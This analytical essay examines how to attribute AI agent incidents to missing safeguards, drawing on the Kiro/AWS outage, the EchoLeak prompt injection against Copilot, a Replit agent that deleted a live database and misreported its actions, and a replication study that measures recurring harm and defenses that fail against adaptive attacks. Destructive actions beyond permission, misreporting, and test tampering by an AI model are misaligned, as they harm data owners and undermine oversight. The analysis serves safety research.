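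Sometimes there is no agreed standard for safeguards. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for a meeting of the company's engineers. According to Tom's Hardware, the note listed among the contributing factors generative AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It blames systems that let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". The note suggests that adequate safeguards were unavailable, or at least not agreed on, while Amazon's public explanation suggests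 that an ordinary limit on the damage was missing or ineffective.

An investigator of a single incident should probably start from the owner's policy, because a broken rule is the easiest thing to prove. An industry baseline is better for comparing companies, although current baselines are crude. In both cases, a claim that a safeguard was missing means little unless the investigator names the standard and its date.

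### Unsafe defaults

Suppose a vendor ships an agent with confirmation switched off by default, and the customer leaves it off. One survey might record a missing safeguard, another might record a misconfiguration, and a third might record nothing because the customer never changed a setting.

There is a case for blaming the customer, who knows which data is sensitive, can read the manual and often wants the convenience. The vendor can't know whether a particular customer's agent edits a shopping list or bank details. But the vendor chooses the default settings for all its customers and can expect many of them never to revisit those settings. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, told Help Net Security that "baseline guardrails must be built into the platforms themselves". She would include isolated execution of tools, narrow and short-lived credentials, and full logs, all available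 without custom engineering by the customer. 1Password sells password and credential management, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

A reasonable test is whether the product is unsafe for a customer who follows the setup instructions and uses it as advertised. If it is, the vendor has a design fault. If it is unsafe only because the customer changed a safe default, the misconfiguration is the customer's.

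The test works well for the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer Nolan describes. He was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly separate real systems from ones that were safe to delete. Claude Code can be set to ask before it acts, but Grigorev had let it plan and carry out the entire change, and he later wrote that this removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He blamed himself for the deletion, which seems right.

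Responsibility is harder to assign when many users turn off a safe default. Nolan reports that some programmers let their agents run with fewer interruptions because it saves time. A vendor that promotes an agent's speed, knowing that customers will disable a tiresome confirmation step to get it, has some responsibility for the incidents that result.

The question hardly arises for McHire. Carroll and Curry call the password a default and Paradox calls it a legacy password, but whichever it was, it protected Paradox's own test account on Paradox's own system. Paradox said, "We take responsibility for this issue. Full stop." McDonald's role was to choose and supervise the supplier. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's said it had ordered Paradox to fix the problem at once and that it holds its suppliers to high standards of data protection.

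### Kiro and the AWS outage

The companies in the McHire case agreed about whose fault it was, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours.

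Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer had inquired about it.

The two accounts overlap more than their difference in tone suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. According to both accounts, AWS later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

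The engineer's permissions were misconfigured by Amazon's own standard, since they were broader than Amazon expected. The second approval was missing, if the Financial Times is right about what was normal. AWS's later decision to require peer review is weaker evidence on this point than it looks, because a company can add a precaution without having been at fault for lacking it. (American federal courts don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make them.)

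Kiro also has its own safeguard, which by default asks the user to authorize each action. Either the engineer had turned this off, which would be a second misconfiguration, or the engineer approved the deletion and the safeguard was ineffective. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the safeguard was off, but neither account establishes which happened.

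Misconfigured permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did, so they can't establish Amazon's separate claim that the cause was "not AI". Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but objects that in this case an agent did. Settling the matter would require comparing how often people and agents with equal permissions delete things they shouldn't.

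Amazon has an interest in its version because it sells Kiro. The newspaper's sources, whom The Decoder's article doesn't identify, may also have had motives. The public evidence best supports the description that an agent made a destructive choice and that the access controls that should have stopped it were too loose.

### EchoLeak and the dispute over prompt injection

Unlike the Kiro incident, which had no attacker, EchoLeak needed one. Researchers at Aim Labs found this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files to answer questions. Kumar and colleagues describe how a crafted email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider. The user did not have to click anything in the email but had to be using Copilot at the time. Their registry records EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realized because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

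TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the Copilot flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own systems, so customers did not have to do anything. A customer could therefore have set every permission correctly and still been exposed. Copilot can read whatever its user may read, and the user was entitled to the data, so the permission check passed and was ineffective as a safeguard. The Aim Labs researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The attack also bypassed a conventional web protection, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*.

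SOC Prime mentions two optional restrictions from Microsoft. One stops Copilot from processing external email, and the other keeps it away from email with a sensitivity label. Both may make Copilot less useful. If customers who did without these restrictions are counted as lacking a safeguard, then every customer who used Copilot on ordinary email, as Microsoft intended, was at fault.

EchoLeak therefore supports the view, which some dispute, that prompt injection is a flaw in how models read text and that no setting removes it. A developer can close one path, as Microsoft did, but attackers will look for others. Microsoft has disclosed more flaws of this general type in 2026. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* classifies one as command injection, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another. Both state that Microsoft has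 fixed the flaw and that users don't need to do anything. The notices are too brief to show whether prompt injection was the method, so they are modest evidence that the problem recurs, but they are good evidence that customers cannot fix some flaws themselves.

The opposing view is that an injected instruction can do no more harm than the agent's permissions allow. Wang writes that agents with narrow, temporary credentials "simply cannot access what they were never granted". On this view, nobody can prevent prompt injection, but a competent owner prepares for it, and a company that suffers a large loss has usually given its agent too much access.

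Both sides can be right, because one is talking about preventing injection and the other about limiting the loss it causes. They still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do under tight permissions. An assistant built to read outside mail alongside confidential files needs the combination of access that makes injection dangerous.

Vendors' rules for reporting security flaws suggest that they tend to treat prompt injection as a flaw in the product. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They found prompt injection in scope at 71 percent and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its trained refusals) at only 27 percent. These must be shares of a smaller group, since 96 of the 264 vendors had no channel for reports and only 18 percent of vendors mentioned AI risks. Still, a vendor that invites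 reports of prompt injection can't easily blame the problem entirely on the customer's settings.

Customers who find such a flaw may have to wait for someone else to fix it. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* cites data from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, showing that the resolution rate for serious findings in AI systems was 38.4 percent in 2026. That was nearly double the previous year's rate but still the lowest of any category, partly because the repair often depends on the model's vendor. An auditor who sees a finding left open for months may attribute the delay to neglect even when the customer has no fix to apply.

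### How cause codes record safeguards

Databases record incidents like these as codes. Verizon developed one of the most widely used sets, VERIS, which it uses in its yearly reports on data breaches. VERIS sorts the actions behind an incident into seven groups, including hacking, misuse and error, and one incident can involve several. Misconfiguration and omission are both types of error, which VERIS defines as anything a person did, or left undone, incorrectly or by accident. This category excludes choices people made on purpose or by default that later proved unwise.

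In the AWS case, permissions broader than Amazon expected would count as a misconfiguration, but that exclusion means a deliberate policy of giving agents the same permissions as engineers would not count as an error, however unwise. A customer's failure to change an unsafe default would not count either. A count of VERIS misconfigurations will therefore be smaller than a count of everything people loosely call badly set up.

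The AI Incident Database has an optional taxonomy of technical failures. According to Kumar and colleagues, it relates a system's goals and methods to the causes of its failure, and labels each cause as known or potential, with a rationale based on evidence. The "potential" label is useful because public reports often support only a reasonable guess about a cause. For example, "the engineer had switched off Kiro's confirmation" would be a potential cause.

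Kumar and colleagues made more of this compulsory in their own Agent Incident Registry. Each record has fields for the agent's part in the event, how independently it acted, what it was able to do, how the event began, which guardrails the source describes and whether anything got past them. When the source doesn't mention guardrails, the coder must enter "unknown", because silence is "not evidence that no guardrail existed". A less careful coder might well enter "missing" after reading a news story about a deleted database that didn't mention a confirmation step.

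That rule leaves many fields blank. The sources don't describe how the controls performed in 390 of the 487 records, or 80 percent, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their statistics for this reason. Their employer sells security products for agents and would have benefited from a finding that most incidents involved missing controls, so they deserve some credit for not claiming one.

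The registry's OWASP codes are complete for every record within OWASP's scope, but they overlap. An agent's unsafe use of a legitimate tool within its granted privileges falls under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", while abuse of credentials or inherited privileges falls under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". The Kiro outage could plausibly receive either code or both. Records in scope average 2.14 codes each.

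Codes can also change after the event. Official vulnerability records state the type of flaw using numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software weaknesses. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the EchoLeak record from August 2025, lists the number for command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which reproduces the record as Microsoft updated it in February 2026, lists the number for injection in general. Both categories describe a failure to neutralize "special elements", such as the punctuation that a database reads as part of a command. A prompt injection can consist of ordinary English, which has no special elements to neutralize, so the repair that either code implies would not fully work.

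Software generates some codes from news coverage. The OECD runs a monitor that collects press reports and generates an explanation of why each event qualifies as an incident or hazard. For the Kiro outage, the generated explanation in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the outage to the AI system's "malfunction", although the summary above it includes Amazon's explanation that the cause was user error. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the later shopping-site outages to poor review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both points. The OECD warns on each page that the content does not represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads only the labels would miss the warning and count the Kiro outage as an AI failure. A researcher who relied on Amazon's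 statement would count it as misconfigured access.

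## When a missing safeguard can be called the cause

"Misconfigured access" and "AI failure" both describe something true about the Kiro outage. Neither establishes what caused it, because that depends on what would have happened if the permissions, or the agent, had been different. People who blame a missing safeguard rarely spell this reasoning out. For the office agent that replaced the paper supplier's account number with a criminal's, it would go like this:

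1. The confirmation step was absent or wrongly set.
2. If it had been present and correctly set, the office would not have paid the criminal.
3. The office could have had a confirmation step, and a stated standard required one.
4. So the lack of a confirmation step caused the loss.

The argument needs a standard for what the office ought to have done, even though that standard had no effect on what physically happened. Without one, far too many things would count as causes. The office would also have kept its money if it had stored its supplier list on paper, if someone at the bank had telephoned to query the payment, or if nobody had bought the agent. People single out the confirmation step because they think the office should have had one. A claim that a missing safeguard caused an incident is therefore partly a judgment about duty, and two investigators can agree on every event in the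 logs and still disagree about whether the missing safeguard was the cause.

A safeguard's absence is usually the easiest part of the claim to prove, as long as somebody names the safeguard. A vague description such as "inadequate security" fits nearly every organization that has had an incident. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) gives an extreme example of the same problem from epidemiology, in which a researcher who treats being over 15 as a risk factor could attribute 100 percent of breast cancer to it.

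### Safeguards that work some of the time

Unless confirmation always works, an investigator can't be sure that it would have saved the money. If clerks caught 90 percent of false changes in tests, a confirmation step would probably have prevented this loss, but the 90 percent applies only if this email was about as convincing as the ones in the tests.

Repeated attempts make a larger difference. If a criminal sends ten emails, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the clerk, at least one succeeds about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The same confirmation step then stops 90 percent of attempts but prevents only about 35 percent of losses. A real clerk would probably grow suspicious after a few emails, so the step should prevent more losses than this, but a vendor's per-attempt test result still can't be used as a per-incident rate.

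The test can also miss a gap that should count as a cause. Suppose the criminal had also bought the office's database key and would have used it if the email had failed. Confirmation would not have saved the money, because the criminal had the key, and changing the key would not have saved it either, because the email worked. Tested separately, neither gap counts as a cause of the loss, although either would if it were the only one. The sensible fix is to test the two gaps together, and the same applies to the two flaws at McHire.

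### Three missing safeguards and 240 percent

More often, several repairs would each have worked without the others. Suppose an agent has no safeguards and faces 1,000 attacks, all of which succeed. Its owner could have installed any of three safeguards that work independently of one another:

| Safeguard, if added alone | Attempts it lets through | Incidents it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
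| Confirmation step | 10% | 900, or 90% |
| Narrow permissions | 20% | 800, or 80% |
| Input filter | 30% | 700, or 70% |

One investigator could correctly attribute 90 percent of the incidents to the missing confirmation step, another 80 percent to permissions, and a third 70 percent to the filter, so the shares would add up to 240 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the three shares overlap. In 504 of the attacks, any one of the three safeguards would have been enough, so those incidents count toward all three shares. In another 398, either of two safeguards would have worked, so those count toward two shares. In 92, only one would have worked, and in the last 6, none would have. Counting each incident once for every share it appears in gives 3 × 504 + 2 × 398 + 92, or 2,400.

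Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group with 35 cases of disease, in which removing smoking would prevent 30 and removing asbestos would prevent 25. The 21 cases that needed both count toward both totals. Levine notes that shares for single factors usually sum to more than 100 percent, and that assigning a case to one factor rather than another is often arbitrary. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids the problem by giving weights to combinations of causes, which sum to exactly 100 percent. For the agent, this method would assign 50.4 percent of the incidents to the lack of all three safeguards together and only 5.4 percent to the lack of confirmation alone.

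The value of a safeguard also depends on which others are already in place. The filter prevents 700 incidents if it is installed first but 14 if it is installed last, because the other two safeguards leave only 20 incidents that it could prevent. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the general principle that the strength of one cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Each safeguard will therefore look more valuable in a survey of companies with few safeguards than in a survey of companies with many.

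The weakest assumption in the example is that the safeguards fail independently. An email subtle enough to pass the filter may also fool the clerk. In the worst case, every attack that beats the confirmation step also beats the other two safeguards, and all three together let through 100 attacks instead of 6. The separate shares would still be 90, 80 and 70 percent, so nobody could use them to tell whether the safeguards fail independently.

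### Hindsight

Investigators already know about the theft when they decide whether the office should have had a confirmation step. In the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, calls hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. Once people know the outcome, the events that led to it seem more noticeable than they were. Before the loss, the office manager may have had forty possible precautions to consider and money for five, but afterward everyone is talking about the confirmation step.

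*Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about software outages, describes how this kind of thinking ("if only" somebody had paid attention) leads engineers to believe that the cause was simple. Another explanation it gives is that engineers who dislike talking about failure want to get the investigation over with.

Documents from before the incident can help establish whether the office had a duty to install the safeguard. If an auditor had told the office in writing that its agent could change bank details without approval, the duty is fairly clear. If requiring approval was one of forty unranked recommendations in a vendor's manual, the case is much weaker. Without such documents, an investigator could ask engineers who haven't heard about the theft which safeguards they would install first, though I know of no incident where anyone has done this.

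### Where the search for a cause stops

Suppose the office did have a confirmation step, but only for new suppliers. One investigator could call that setting the cause. Another might ask who chose it and learn that the clerks had complained about constant prompts. They complained because their manager judged them by the number of orders they processed, and the manager did so because head office had cut the purchasing staff by half. The root cause could be the setting, the manager or the staffing cut, depending on where the investigator stopped.

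Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, makes a general version of this objection in the 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. A chain of causes has no well-defined beginning, so the choice of a root cause is "a purely pragmatic question regarding the stopping rule". Investigators who want to assign blame often stop at the first suitable person or thing they find. Most of the reports Leveson had studied on aerospace accidents involving software blamed somebody, usually the operators, and never explained why the operators had made their mistakes.

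Leveson's example of the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how many explanations can fit the same events. The crew had clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot typed the wrong thing and nobody caught it. Two concern checks the crew skipped. The other five are that the chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo, that the computer gave no warning, that the airline's training didn't cover duplicate codes, that the chart maker hadn't told airlines about the differences, and that no international standard existed. She argues that each one fully explains the events, and that choosing among them may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. Several of the seven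 are missing safeguards, but the airline, the computer's designers and the chart maker would each have had to supply a different one.

According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, an investigator's assumptions about how accidents happen also shape the analysis and, in turn, its results. In the 1930s "domino" model, most of the dominoes concern the person who made the mistake, so an investigator who uses it will tend to conclude that someone was careless.

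In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts this "person approach", which looks for forgetfulness or inattention in the people nearest the accident, with a "system approach". Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues summarize his theory, usually called the Swiss cheese model, as one in which safety barriers are absent or break down at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that precede them, supervision, and the organization. Blaming a missing confirmation step instead of the clerk who was tricked moves the explanation up at least one level. But the finding can easily turn into a person approach for companies, in which investigators blame a careless customer and don't look further at the product or the people who sold it. Commentators on recent AI hacking incidents are divided in a similar way. Scientific American quotes one expert who stresses the human decisions that made the incidents possible and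 another who sees a separate problem in the routes the agents chose.

Cook goes further than either Reason or Leveson and calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He argues that a serious accident needs several failures, each necessary and none sufficient on its own, so it has no isolated cause. This is convincing for the hospitals and power stations he has in mind, which have many layers of defense. It is less convincing for an agent that has full control of a live database and nothing to stop it, because one bad command may be enough. Even where Cook is right that several failures were needed, the missing safeguard was still one of the causes.

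Leveson has a more troubling objection, based on the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. A worker had left out a disk that should have sealed off a pipe during washing. But the company had spent years cutting maintenance, staff and refrigeration, and Leveson argues that something else would have set off an accident if the disk had been in place. On this view, a missing safeguard can be a cause of the accident on a given night and still make little difference to whether the plant has an accident that year. A claim that the harm "would not have occurred" with the safeguard in place should therefore specify the period it covers.

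### Choosing what to fix

The office manager still has to decide what to buy. Nobody can repair everything that contributed to a loss, so knowing that there were many causes doesn't help much in deciding how to spend a budget. Even investigations of major incidents are limited in scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explicitly described its review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as less than a full root-cause investigation.

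Levine's work suggests a way to choose which missing safeguard to call the cause without claiming to have found the root cause. She argues that saying a share of disease is "due to" some factor means little until somebody names the intervention that would remove that factor. Diet and liposuction could both reduce obesity, with very different effects on the number of deaths. Similarly, "due to missing access control" becomes useful when it is restated as a prediction, such as "Given the safeguards already in place, requiring approval for every change to bank details would have prevented about 80 percent of losses like this one and added two minutes to each change." The manager can compare that with other proposals. Whether the office had a duty to require approval earlier is a separate question, which matters more to its insurer.

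Cook would still object that fixes aimed at the last step before an accident make a system more complicated, and that the same accident was already very unlikely to happen again because the system's hidden flaws keep changing. He may be right about a single hospital, but thousands of customers may run the same AI agent with the same defaults, so the conditions that led to one customer's accident may already exist at another's. Researchers can test whether agents repeat a reported mistake under the same conditions.

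### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a November 2026 preprint from Texas A&M University, do this with a system called ROGUE-AI. They treat an incident report as a causal claim that an agent, doing a certain task in a certain environment, took an action that caused harm because of a hazard. By "hazard" they mean the part of the environment that the report blames, which is narrower than the term's meaning in incident reporting. They rebuild the environment offline, run AI models in it, and measure

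Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

This is the probability of harm with the hazard minus the probability of harm without it. The "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves. A survey can't do that, so its correlations may only reflect general carelessness. Here the two environments are supposed to differ only in the hazard, and the one without it is called a matched control. If agents caused harm in 40 of 100 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 100 without it, the effect would be 39 percentage points.

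Wang and colleagues' main example is an incident in which a Replit agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a customer, during a code freeze. Nobody had attacked the agent. It misreported what it had done, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Wang and colleagues read the report of the incident as attributing the deletion to the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site.

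In the rebuilt version, a user reports during a code freeze that a search function is broken. Testing and live use share one database, which is documented in a project file. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that fixes the search and then runs the tests, as most programmers would, deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Afterward, a program checks the database for the deletion, since an agent's own account can't be trusted.

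Wang and colleagues report that current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of 15 control sessions. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 sessions. Two finished products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, wiped nothing in three sessions each and asked for permission instead. If these figures are right, most of the deletions must have come from the other models in the study, probably Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

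The near-zero rate of harm in the control is also less informative than it looks, because it is almost guaranteed. Before running any model, the researchers check that even a deliberately reckless agent can't cause the harm in the control. The useful number is how often an agent doing ordinary work runs into the hazard when it is present.

The experiment supports calling the shared database *a* cause, but not *the* cause, because other changes would have protected the records too. Replit could have kept the live database's password from the agent, or required approval for anything that touched live data. This is the same problem as in the earlier example with three safeguards and the 240 percent, except that here one row of the table has been tested.

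### From 253 reports to 108 replications

The Replit case is one of 253 incidents that ROGUE-AI's own AI agents found through web searches, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents checked each incident against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, could not confirm 7, and found that the sources contradicted the other 2. According to a headline about one of those two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

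That left 244 incidents. The researchers kept an incident if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and if it could be rebuilt without training a model. This excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and incidents involving agents whose owners were malicious, leaving 199. The researchers sorted these into 38 classes by setting and root cause, chose the one or two best-documented incidents from each class, and later added others. They ended up with 108 replications of 96 incidents.

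Incidents that hurt real users differ from attacks that researchers demonstrate. Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only 2 of the 72 were prompt injection. Another 89 were demonstrations on products already on sale; 88 of these demonstrations involved an attacker, and 76 were prompt injection. The rest came from vendors' own evaluations (28) and reports on attack campaigns (10).

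Criminals may use prompt injection without it appearing in public reports, because the victim of a successful data theft may never find out. When an agent deletes a customer's files, by contrast, the angry customer may post about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a catalog of public reports over-represents the incidents people write about.

### The nine root-cause labels

Each incident has one root-cause label, which completes the sentence "the agent's action produced the harm because it...":

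| Label | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | followed text from a web page, email or other outside source | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | did something drastic without the approval or limit that a person would have needed | 27 |
| Goal overreach | went outside its assignment, for example by tampering with tests | 27 |
| Wrong target | acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 |
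| Untrusted component | relied on a tool or package that was malicious, or that changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 |
| Fabrication | stated something false that someone relied on | 6 |
| Failure escalation | made an error worse while trying to recover from it | 2 |
| Manipulation | gave in to persuasion or pressure in conversation | 1 |

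"Unchecked authority" is the closest of these to a missing safeguard, but its count of 27 of the 199 incidents, or 14 percent, doesn't measure how many involved one. When two causes fit, the labelers choose the one nearest to the agent's decision, and they use "unchecked authority" only if nothing else applies. If an agent deletes the wrong database with nobody's approval, they label the incident "wrong target", although an approval step might have saved the data. Likewise, narrow permissions might have limited the damage in many of the 82 cases of untrusted instruction. Wang and colleagues are applying a stopping rule, as Leveson describes, but they state theirs explicitly.

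Two AI models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, separately labeled every incident on six questions, including the root cause, the type of attacker and the kind of harm. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled their disagreements, which affected 134 incidents. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across the six questions, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agreed. These are respectable scores, but both models may misread a news story in the same way, and kappa would count that as agreement.

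One of the researchers then read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with the labeled root cause in all of them. The researcher could probably see the labels while reading, which would make this agreement weaker evidence that they are correct. In a stricter check, GPT-5.6-luna labeled the 72 incidents in the wild again without seeing the existing labels, and matched the root cause in 55 (kappa 0.70). But GPT-5.6-luna had also settled the original disagreements, so this check was not fully independent, and no person labeled the whole set from scratch.

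Labels for safeguards are probably less reliable than labels for attacks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on AI agents, two coders agreed on the main class of attack in 79 percent of the records they had both identified (kappa 0.75). They agreed in only 41 percent on where a safeguard should take effect (kappa 0.37). Any percentage of incidents "due to" a particular missing safeguard depends on the second kind of judgment.

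The root-cause label is also a weak predictor of whether an incident will happen again. It accounts for 18 percent of the variation in how often harm recurred in the replications, compared with 75 percent for the details of the individual replication and 2 percent for the choice of model.

### How often the harm recurred

Wang and colleagues ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times each in every version of every replication. Depending on the model, the agents caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, at the low end, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five models.

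These averages combine very different situations. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and they split on the other 39. So an agent is quite safe in some situations and almost certain to do damage in others, rather than facing a steady risk of about one in four. Its owner usually won't know in advance which kind of situation it is in.

For all five models, replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection did, a result the study's summary also emphasizes. The difference was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 0 of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions and 26 percent of sessions with no attacker. This doesn't hold for attackers in general. Malicious tools and packages were the most dangerous category for every model, with harm in 49 to 73 percent of sessions, and for three of the five models, replications with an attacker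 did slightly more harm overall than those without. The injected text was also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would write another email if the first failed.

### What the 89 percent includes

Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 percent of its replications. Most readers would take this to mean that the blamed cause held up in 89 percent of cases. It means that in 96 of 108 replications, some model caused the harm at least once, at some stage of the project:

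| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, statistically supported | 32 |
| Harm in the main runs, but too little for the statistical test | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, with no control to compare | 2 |
| No harm in the main runs, harm later with an older or weaker model | 23 |
| No harm in the main runs, harm in later rounds of changes and reruns | 16 |
| Never reproduced | 12 |

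"Statistically supported" means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between the incident sessions and the controls, after correcting for testing many replications at once. Only the 32 replications in the first row, 30 percent of the total, meet that standard in the main runs. Up to seven of them have weaknesses. Five had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, and in two, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any mail the agent sent caused "harm".

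The later successes are weaker evidence. When a replication produced no harm, the researchers read the transcripts to find out why, then tried older models or adjusted the replication and ran it again. They reasonably limited the adjustments to giving the agent more turns, restoring details that the report mentioned, or removing details that it didn't, and they made the same changes to the controls. But repeating a test until harm appears or the permitted changes run out will find more harm than testing once. The older models included Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that reproduced an accidental $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet when none of the five main models did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that current models no longer make the mistake, but the cause may also be something specific to Llama-3.1-8B.

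Kiro's deletion of an AWS environment is among the 12 incidents that never reproduced in the cloud-operations version. This doesn't support either Amazon's account or the newspaper's. The public reports contain the destructive command but very little about what led up to it, and without Amazon's logs the researchers had to guess at the earlier conversation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also notes that public accounts often contain too little information to grade or interpret an incident properly. EchoLeak didn't reproduce either, because the model recognized the planted request as an attack and refused it.

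Missing logs also weaken the evidence from successful replications. Few reports name the model involved, so the researchers used current ones, and they reconstructed the mechanism where a report omitted it. A supported replication therefore shows only that an incident *could* happen this way today, and the original may have happened differently. To test how much the results depend on who builds the replication, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the existing versions. The overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two sets' results on whether the harm would recur matched for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

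### Removing a hazard is different from adding a safeguard

The comparison of 18 to 33 percent with at most 1 percent shows the effect of removing a hazard. The Replit control removes the shared database, and doesn't add a confirmation step or restrict the agent's permissions. Removing the hazard may be the better remedy where it is possible, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that eliminating hazards, or making them much less likely, works better than adding redundant protection. But an assistant that reads mail from strangers can't do its job without that mail. In cases like that, testing whether a missing safeguard caused the harm requires keeping the hazard and adding the safeguard.

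About half of the replications also ran in versions of that sort, with defenses taken from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. The researchers wrote "adaptive" variants for some of them, which attempt the same harmful action in a different form. Adding up the results for the five models gives these totals:

| Defense | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
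| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as narrow credentials or spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Most of the defenses worked well until the form of the action changed. For example, a check that blocks a list of forbidden locations doesn't block a location that isn't on the list. The 28 percent matters when attributing incidents to missing controls, because a company could install such a check, satisfy its auditor and remain exposed.

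Confirmation's result of 0 of 135 is the best it could do, because a program played the user and approved only actions that the task had asked for. A real user might get tired, hurry, or believe a convincing email. It is also hard to estimate how confirmation affects task completion. GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defense, but the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation, and the two groups of tasks weren't the same. That difference in tasks also prevents a clean before-and-after comparison of the harm rates in the table.

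One replication allows a clean comparison. A user approves a tool, and the tool's description later changes to something malicious. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, which stayed the same, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description, which the system checked at every use. Both systems had an approval step, so survey respondents asked whether there was one would have answered "yes" for both.

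Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after everything the agent read, in replications where the model had usually caused harm. Each warning described the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would drop the live database. The warnings reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 percent of sessions for the other models. A neutral note of the same length left harm at 83 to 98 percent, so the content of the warning made the difference. But the people who wrote the warnings already knew how each incident had ended, and an owner who knew beforehand that the tests would drop the live database would presumably have fixed the tests.

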